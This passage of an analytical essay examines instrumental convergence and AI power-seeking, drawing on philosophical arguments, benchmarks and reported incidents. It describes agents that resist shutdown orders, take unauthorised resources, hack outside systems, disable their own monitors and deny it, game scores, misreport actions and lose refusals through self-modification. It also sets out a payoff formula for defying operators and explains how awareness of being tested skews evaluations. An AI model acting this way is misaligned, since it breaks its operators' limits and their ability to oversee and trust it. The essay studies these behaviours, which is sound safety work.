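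An agent can be biased toward having more choices without being biased toward staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game allows up to nine rounds, the agent has ten possible plans, from playing no rounds to playing all nine. Nine of those plans begin with roulette, so an agent equally likely to follow any of the ten would probably pull the trigger.

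Gallow and Turner disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what an agent can care about. In the small case with four end states, only the end states matter. Gallow lets the agent care about every detail of how it gets there, so an agent with random preferences is as likely to dislike buying servers as to like it. The forecaster values only accuracy, so a server matters to it only through its effect on the forecast. Gallow's objection is stronger for an AI that has learned in training to respect budgets and permissions for their own sake.

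Gallow's result about pairs of plans is also compatible with a strong tendency in the first step. Suppose the forecaster can either stay with one server or buy more and then pursue one of three projects. None of these four plans is more likely than another to be preferred when the two are compared, but three of the four begin with buying servers. In a forum discussion, someone objected that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" about what random desires would favour in that case. His analysis shows that a general bias toward resources remains unproven, but doesn't rule one out.

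### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- **Useful:** power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- **Likely:** many intelligent agents would probably pursue it.
- **Catastrophic:** they would probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad doesn't dispute that power is useful, but argues that the leading arguments don't establish the catastrophic claim. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An AI that disempowered humanity to achieve its goal would have to give almost no weight to anything else. Sharadin adds, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that Bostrom's argument needs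 an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For the forecaster, an action promotes the goal if it raises the forecaster's expected accuracy.

Thorstad thinks Turner's theorems don't show that an agent that avoids being switched off would want to rule anyone. If its goal is to save the whales, it may avoid being switched off because that puts it in the best position to save them.

Thorstad also questions the counting with an example called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the left path now leads to 97 such states and the right path still leads to three states in the outside world, the same argument gives a 97% chance that an agent with random goals will go left and count sheep. Either this prediction is good and the shutdown problem has an easy solution,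 or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep states as much the same, and the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

This is a serious objection to using the count as a forecast, because the count depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. The objection matters less when we know the agent's goal. The forecaster gets no accuracy from counting sheep, so it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it would avoid being switched off.

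Thorstad also objects that real agents don't get their values by shuffling. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one. Similarly, training selects an AI's values instead of drawing them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

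Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training because language models understand human values well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research and explained why this would be wrong. The answer shows that the model could recognise a harmful plan, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could carry one out, because an agent can understand a value without sharing it.

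### When would more computing power be worth a conflict?

Suppose the forecaster's accuracy with *c* servers is 100 − 20/*c*. It scores 80 with one server, 90 with two and 98 with ten. If the ministry deducts 0.1 points for each server, the forecaster's score is highest with 14, because a fifteenth would add less than 0.1 points of accuracy. A modest purchase is then enough, even though the forecaster's only goal is a high score.

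Now suppose the ministry deducts nothing but refuses to provide more than ten servers. With a million servers, the forecaster could score almost 100, but it would have to defy its operators to get them. If the attempt fails, they switch it off and it scores nothing. The comparison has the same form as the one for risky self-improvement. If *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *r* is the chance that the operators would switch the forecaster off even if it obeyed, and success would remove that threat, defiance pays when

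*s* × (value with more resources) > (1 − *r*) × (value with present resources).

| System | Value now | Value with more resources | *r* | Defiance pays if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster with ten servers | 98 | 100 | 0 | 98% |
| Forecaster with one server | 80 | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Forecaster with ten servers that may be switched off | 98 | 100 | 50% | 49% |
| System that grows as much grain as possible | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

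The forecaster with ten servers could gain little from a conflict and lose nearly everything, so it would start one only if it was almost sure to win. The grain-growing system would start one with a one in 500 chance of winning. A threat of shutdown makes even the forecaster much more willing to start a conflict, because obeying no longer protects what it has.

A modest goal deters the forecaster from resisting its operators only while they can probably stop it. As its chance of success (*s*) approaches 100%, even a gain of two points of accuracy becomes enough reason to resist them. Tarsney expects predictions of power-seeking to work best in this situation.

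Thorstad's bank example suggests that operators could be protected, whatever their strength, if the agent also cared about something besides its main goal. As with the rule against opening private records, the penalty has to exceed the gain. For a forecaster with ten servers that was certain to win, the penalty would have to be more than 2 points, or more than 51 if the forecaster had a 50% chance of being switched off anyway. For the grain-growing system, it would have to be more than 999.

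## Do today's systems show these tendencies?

Thorstad accepts that power would be useful to many agents but doubts that they would pursue it. Researchers can now test this because many language models act as agents with tools. In controlled tests, leading models sometimes take resources or override controls without permission, but rarely, in about 1% of tasks in one benchmark and 5% of runs in another. Agents at two companies went much further during training and internal testing. Nearly all of this evidence concerns resources, survival and concealment. Researchers have hardly measured whether models seek information without limit or try to modify themselves.

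### What researchers have tested

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of tests. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models computer work that a remote assistant might do, and left a shortcut available. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models ran a Linux server while the researchers looked for actions that went beyond the job. InstrumentalEval is an older set of 76 written scenarios in which a model has to say what it would do. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used it to follow one model through its training.

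| Tendency | Instrumental Choices | SysAdmin | InstrumentalEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | – | unnecessary data collection, counted under resources | – |
| Self-modification | hidden notes for later sessions (one task of seven) | changes to the agent's own shutdown code, counted under self-preservation | – |
| Resources | another team's budget, a restricted reserve, an account with more computing power (three tasks) | hoarding resources, taking extra permissions | breaking into computer systems |
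| Survival and concealment | overriding maintenance, cost or shutdown controls (three tasks) | resisting shutdown, hiding actions | evading shutdown, running copies of itself, deception |

No test measures information-seeking separately. A direct test would give an agent a question, let it find a complete answer, and record whether it kept searching. It would then block access to an archive and vary how much the archive could still improve the answer. Tang and colleagues' planning tasks come a little closer than these benchmarks, since models uncovered many facts that couldn't affect the plan. But that looks more like poor judgment about what matters than a push to keep learning.

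The evidence on self-modification is almost as thin. In one *Instrumental Choices* task, an agent that answers support tickets can leave hidden notes for its own later sessions instead of using the approved handover queue. That task and the three others with low counts together produced 13 shortcuts in 960 runs. Some agents do rewrite their own code, and may become less safe as they do, but developers built them to rewrite it.

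### When do models take a shortcut?

Each task in *Instrumental Choices* has an official procedure. In the budget task, for example, a cloud service will slow down unless the agent covers a shortfall. The agent may scale the service down and ask for an extension. The shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. A program then checks the accounts and files, so the score doesn't depend on how the agent explains itself.

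Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran the seven tasks under eight conditions, three times for each of the ten models. Models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Each condition had 210 runs. The counts below follow from the published total and differences.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
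| Vague rules | 14 |
| Success described as critical | 4 |
| Success critical, with "existential" framing | 3 |
| Rules allow the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route blocked | 37 |

In 18 of the 86 runs, the agent broke no rule because the condition allowed the shortcut. Models took the allowed shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it was useless. If they were simply in the habit of taking any available shortcut, its usefulness would not have made this difference. Usefulness therefore seems to be part of the cause, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts.

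Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect. Raising the stakes had none, which may seem odd for an agent that weighs consequences. But consider what such an agent gains from a shortcut:

gain = V × (P(success with the shortcut) − P(success without it)) − penalty,

where V is the value of finishing the task and the penalty is whatever weight the agent gives to the rule. With the official route open, models succeeded through it in 95.7% of runs, so the difference in brackets was close to zero and a larger V could hardly matter. Blocking the route made the difference large. The researchers didn't combine high stakes with a blocked route, so their result leaves open whether higher stakes would matter when the shortcut is the only way to succeed.

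Models held back in 173 of 210 runs, even with the route blocked. When GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short, it took them from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

In 83 of the 86 cases, a review of the logs supported the explanation that the agent was taking a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of them the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the boundary. Opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it, but ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain most cases. Some agents also misreported what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash called one unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", though the researchers don't treat such errors as proof of deliberate deception.

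Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17% of runs and together produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. All ten models had the same tasks and tools, so the difference probably comes from how companies trained them. In a follow-up with a blocked route, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a policy reminder to the instructions reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck.

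*SysAdmin* found even less. Each of seven models worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 51 of them as power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40. The corrected rate was 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.54% for GPT-5.2, 1.03% for Claude Opus 4.6 and below 1% for the other four models. Unauthorised changes to the server were the most common type, followed by resource acquisition. Self-preservation and concealment were rarer still.

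Even the highest of these rates is doubtful evidence of power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks, and after finishing one task it often began the next without being asked, guessing at the instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its flagged behaviour to hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

Two of the four conditions included a threat to shut the model down if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The threat alone didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with the threat and 14 of 700 without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed, and it openly gave its pass rate as the reason. This is a kind of self-preservation, but it consists mostly of doing more of the assigned work.

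The researchers also sent an order, with the correct verification code, to stop work because of a security incident. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of the time. An agent protecting its goal might act this way, but so might one wary of forged messages. Opus argued that an impostor could have copied the code, and the researchers could not send Claude models a mid-conversation order through the more trusted system channel. *SysAdmin* counts these refusals separately from power-seeking.

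### Does training strengthen these tendencies?

If power helps with many tasks, training that rewards success might make a model more inclined to seek power. Alparslan and colleagues looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released 16 checkpoints, or copies saved at successive stages of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Each checkpoint responded to the same 76 scenarios, and GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour such as evading shutdown.

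| Checkpoint | Answers showing the behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly noise, because the neighbouring checkpoints scored 34% and 38%, and a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at that step. The later fall is better supported because it continued over many checkpoints, the judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers, and a larger model from the same family also fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

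These are written answers to questions, so they don't show what a model would do with real tools. Some of the scenarios are also leading, such as a request for a plan "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". The final model may have become less inclined to make such plans, or only less likely to describe them.

The fall makes sense if training strengthens whatever raises the score. A program that checks a mathematics answer gives a model no extra credit for surviving or acquiring computers. But agents that learn by working with tools may reach the answer by breaking out of their limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio,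 quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), explains that if the scoring program misses the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the cheating becomes more likely next time.

### Incidents during training and testing

ROME is a coding agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained partly by reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the alerts recurred, at times that matched when the agent was running code. ROME had used computing power meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Its task instructions didn't call for either action, and it didn't need them to complete the tasks.

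The largest incident on record took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult computer-security problems, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Agents used flaws in shared software to reach the internet and break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for ways to pass their tests.

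Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another. Most of these agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read online that the grader would also check their method, so they kept working for days to find a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check the method, so the extra work earned no credit.

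The agents were supposed to work separately, but they built a message board and divided the work. Some stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access, information and credentials that might help the group. Others read the board and refused to join in, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents* (Shepparton News) reports that some models tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records, and that agents also cheated on tests unrelated to computer security. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months.

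After the July incident, OpenAI set up a public page for such cases. Forlini reports that it listed 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, and that the company had found many of them only months later. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. This case comes closest to supporting the claim that an agent will treat a limit on learning as an obstacle. However, the agent broke the limit to finish a research task, so the case doesn't show a general drive to learn. In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. In its written reasoning, the model first questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the owner had in effect abandoned the money.

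*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in one case an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". This would be self-modification if the obligation was part of the agent's own instructions.

OpenAI disclosed two further cases on October 20. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that a GPT-6.1 Sol agent repairing a testing system switched off security alerts after someone had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial.

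### Which explanation fits?

An agent might do these things because it reasons that they serve its goal. But it might also find them by chance while exploring, learn them because its training rewards success regardless of method, or do them just because it keeps trying.

*Let It Flow* calls ROME's behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training. The label is stronger than the evidence, because the paper doesn't identify a goal that the mining served. Cryptocurrency would help a coding agent only if it could spend it on something it wanted. Exploration is a simpler explanation for how the mining began. A language model's training data may well have included text about mining software, and reinforcement learning lets the model try many sequences of actions. If one run in 100,000 led to mining, a million runs would contain about ten cases. The alerts were also intermittent, with no clear pattern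 over time, which fits occasional accidents better than a growing strategy.

A score that counts only success could then have let the mining continue, since it would not penalize wasted computing power. Persistence explains little here, because mining did not help the agent finish its tasks. The explanation would change if ROME had tried to keep or spend the money, or if it had mined more often as training went on.

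Persistence and badly aimed rewards fit the July incident much better. OpenAI lists four causes: agents cheated to get higher scores, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The benchmark results also fit this explanation. In *Instrumental Choices*, shortcuts became much more common when the official route was blocked. In *SysAdmin*, the judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks on which a model needed 16 to 20 turns (a turn is a command and its result), compared with 1.0% of those that took five turns or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, which tried for four or five turns and then moved on, was flagged least often. But it finished at most 43% of its tasks under any condition, so a developer who wants capable agents can't simply copy its habits.

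Agents also reasoned instrumentally when they broke into a company because it might hold an answer. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi describes this kind of behaviour, in which models get round their restrictions to complete the assigned task, as an early form of instrumental convergence. The agents that collected access and credentials for the group went further, because these could help with problems other than their own.

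Even so, instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different final goals, and these agents all worked on similar security problems, had similar training and copied one another. Their behavior shows that agents can pursue access as a means to an end, but it is much weaker evidence that agents with unrelated goals would do the same.

These explanations can all be true at once. Training that rewards success produces an agent that keeps trying, and such an agent will reason its way to routes that nobody intended. OpenAI also contributed by giving its agents problems that may have had no solution, allowing some of them an enormous amount of computing for reasoning, and not monitoring that reasoning during the tests. The company doesn't have a satisfying explanation for the October cases yet, and it hasn't determined whether the agents followed their instructions too eagerly or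 tend to evade monitoring. Finding out would require checking whether such agents also disable monitors when their instructions give them no excuse.

### Why low rates are hard to read

A system that takes few or no shortcuts in a few hundred runs can still take them often enough to matter. Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*, but if its true rate were 1.8%, it would still have a 5% chance of that result. And if a company ran a million tasks a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 cases daily.

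The judge may also have missed some power-seeking. To check that it could recognise the behaviour, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and to persist when told to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This test shows that the judge can catch open power-seeking, but not whether it can catch hidden power-seeking, because an agent ordered to seek power has no reason to hide it. The human reviewers read only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed and assumed that the rest were harmless too. If the judge had missed power-seeking in just 1% of those tasks, the true total would be 67 cases instead of 40.

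How often a model behaves this way also depends on the setting. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Its customers may therefore see far less of this behaviour than its researchers do. Short tests, however, can understate the behaviour. *SysAdmin* allowed 25 turns per task, while the agents in the July incident worked for days and took greater risks the more they reasoned.

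Incident counts are even less useful for estimating how often systems behave this way. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an AI agent search public documents. METR drew 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These numbers depend heavily on how much each company publishes. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

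Models may also behave well because they suspect a test. In *Instrumental Choices*, reviewers found clear signs of this suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 runs, and the agent avoided the shortcut in ten of those 11. The reviewers could count only suspicions that a model put into words. One of the Gemini models wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." An agent that obeys for this reason might stop obeying once it believes that nobody is testing it.

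A low rate of rule-breaking in tests could be misleading if the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. For example, a model might break a rule in 30 of 1,000 test scenarios and suspect a test in 950 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, it breaks the rule 3% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. But if it never breaks the rule when it suspects a test, all 30 cases fall among the other 50 scenarios, so it breaks the rule in 60% of the scenarios where it doesn't suspect one.

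This model's rate when it suspects nothing could lie anywhere between these figures, since it may suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway. To find out, researchers need either tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work or a reliable way to see why it acted. For now they depend largely on the reasoning models write down. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that the field is unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning people can't read.

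## What happens when AI systems are used to improve AI systems?

Researchers have hardly tested whether AI systems would modify themselves on their own initiative, but several groups have built systems that do it when instructed. These systems raise their scores in coding, research and mathematics, though some lose safe behaviors in the process. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. In all these cases, people chose the project and decided how to score the results. There is much less evidence that an improved system is better at making the next improvement.

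### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, often called a harness. The harness determines what the model reads, which tools it can use and how it checks its work. Rewriting the harness takes no training, so many self-improving agents rewrite it and leave the model's weights unchanged.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent and let it edit its own harness. The system only has to test whether a change helps, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that it would.

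1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the benchmark, starting with ten tasks. Stronger agents go on to more.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the cycle begins again.

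An agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a change that doesn't help yet may lead to a better one later.

The system ran for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from open-source software, the share of problems it solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models did not change. The gains came from better tools for editing files, better handling of long texts and a step for reviewing solutions.

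Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a similar system, AIDE², for an agent that does AI research. In its inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measure of how well the code works, such as the accuracy of a model that it trains. The agent edits the code until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent. AIDE² grades each research agent *a* by its average result on T tasks:

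g(*a*) = (1/T) × Σ (score of *a*'s solution to task *t* on hidden data), summed over the tasks.

AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats every earlier one. In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

Some of those seven may have been lucky. If 100 equally good agents received random grades, the *k*th grade would have a 1/*k* chance of being the highest so far, so the record would change about 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 times without any improvement. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks that played no part in choosing it, which is better evidence of improvement. One was a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the graded tasks.

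Because the budget in AIDE² was fixed, an agent couldn't raise its grade by spending more and had to use the money better. The first agent put its whole history into every request to the language model. The final agent wrote short summaries instead, which made its requests 7 to about 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks and left money for more attempts. This is efficiency in Omohundro's sense, and it involved no resource acquisition.

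The final agent is also hard to understand. One of its rules is a penalty meant to stop it from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but the penalty didn't change its choice in any of the outside tests. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which of the other parts matter.

### Models that edit their own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a language model change itself more directly. The model, Qwen3.5 27B, has 27 billion weights. It sees its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, reads its own weights and internal states, and writes new values with a short program. It can run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software blocks ordinary training, so the model has to work out each change for itself. One of its tools replaces a table of weights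 W with

W − α*uu*ᵀW,

where *u* is a direction in the model's internal states. If α is 0.3, whatever W contributes in that direction becomes 30% weaker.

The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Fewer answers hit the length limit after the edit. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached that limit. The model could also leave itself unchanged, and did so in five of the eight sessions in this series.

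Smaller models in the same family failed with the same tools. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits. The 4-billion-weight model tried edits that left it unable to solve anything, then withdrew them. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, even though its own tests had not supported the change. As the theory suggests, self-modification is dangerous for an agent that judges its changes badly, and here a larger model judged them better.

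| System | What it changes | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | harness | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | harness | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| AIDE² | harness | hidden research grade | 0.703 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | weights | 490 new mathematics problems | 57.2% | 63.8% |

### Losing safety habits

A loop that keeps any change that raises a coding score has no mechanism for preserving qualities the score doesn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to safety when agents change their model, memory, tools or workflow (the order and arrangement of their working steps).

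Every system tested that changed its own model by inventing practice tasks and training on them became less safe, even when the practice material contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in two models checked every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

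In the memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies. In the workflow test, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging how an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B tackled coding tasks. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful software. They also tried to correct the agents' behavior by prompting the first to treat its memories as references and the second to consider safety when choosing an answer.

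| Change | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result probably arose because the workflow AFlow produced gave the model three chances to comply. It made three separate attempts and chose among them, tending to favour the most detailed answer, a step that looks harmless and helps with ordinary programming. If the agent refuses 36.3% of the time on a single attempt, three independent attempts will all be refusals only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The model itself need not have become any more willing to do harm.

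In one test of tools, agents wrote a program for a harmless task and later met a similar task with a hidden danger. An agent might, for example, write a tool for unpacking archives and then have to unpack an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 cases, the agents acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In a second test, agents had to decide whether to adopt programs from the internet that contained malicious code. The most careful model refused 7.28% of them, or 69.0% when the researchers told it to check for danger first. Neither test compares an agent before and after a change, so both mainly measure how carelessly these 2025-era models handled tools.

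These agents didn't defend their safety habits the way a rational agent would defend a goal. They may have been unable to foresee the effect of the changes, or the habits may never have been part of any goal.

### Gaming the score

An agent that learns from feedback can learn to get good feedback without doing its job. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds of conversation. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then offered refunds much more freely, and its safety record fell sharply at round 60. In another scenario, a medical agent whose memory linked reassurance with good ratings told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

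With such memories, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the historically popular action over the user's or the business's interests in more than 60% of cases, while none of the models did so without them. The researchers invented the memories, so the figure doesn't measure how often real agents would acquire them.

AIDE² had the opposite result. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether the programs also helped when they ran inside the training of real models. An agent gamed this test if its program was fast only in isolation. The first agent gamed it in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%. The loop had never measured this behaviour, but it had graded agents on data they couldn't see while they worked, so tricks that only worked on visible data didn't improve an agent's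 grade. Grading on hidden data is much like the validation gate that Wang and colleagues proposed for self-modifying systems.

One of AIDE²'s scoring programs crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch to fix this. The repair was useful, but an agent with enough access to repair a test may also be able to weaken it.

### How far have the companies gone?

Rewriting a harness is only a small part of AI development. Companies also train new models, which requires people or machines to choose experiments, write and run code, and interpret the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) contains the company's most detailed account of how much of this work its model Claude now does.

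In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since writing code is only part of the work. If it takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 56% as long as before, a speedup of only 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Code review already limits Anthropic in this way, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

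Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up, as much as possible, a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so nobody should expect real training to become 52 times faster, but the models can be compared fairly because they all got the same exercise.

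Claude has done better than people on at least one larger project, which studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

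AI systems remain weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

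Later figures suggest the change has continued. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI announced its research intern a month later. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the industry similarly in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

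### Who supplies the pressure?

These systems improve themselves because developers told them to. The Darwin Gödel Machine prompts each parent for a new feature, and AIDE² has a fixed rule for keeping the highest-graded version. Fan and colleagues asked their model for an edit that would reduce its failures without lowering its accuracy. None of these experiments can show whether an agent would choose to modify itself. To test that, researchers would have to give an agent an unrelated job and write access to its own code, then see whether it edits the code more often when the edits would help with the job.

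The experiments are weak evidence against Salib's prediction that AI systems would hesitate to improve themselves because they might lose their goals. When the Qwen model withdrew an edit, it did so in response to accuracy tests, and Fan and colleagues don't report that it showed any concern about its goals. But Salib's prediction applies only to systems that reason about their goals, and the Qwen model may not.

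Feedback itself also creates some pressure to change. The customer-service agent began giving away refunds without being told to, because a refund had once led to a high rating, much as training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward.

Most of the pressure at the companies comes from ordinary commercial and scientific motives. Research tends to become more expensive as the easy discoveries run out, and Srikanth and colleagues present self-improvement as a way to counter this. Competition adds to the pressure. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published concerns about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that slowing down alone could let less cautious companies catch up. A company can therefore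 keep working on recursive self-improvement while believing that slower development would be safer for everyone.

### Repeated or recursive?

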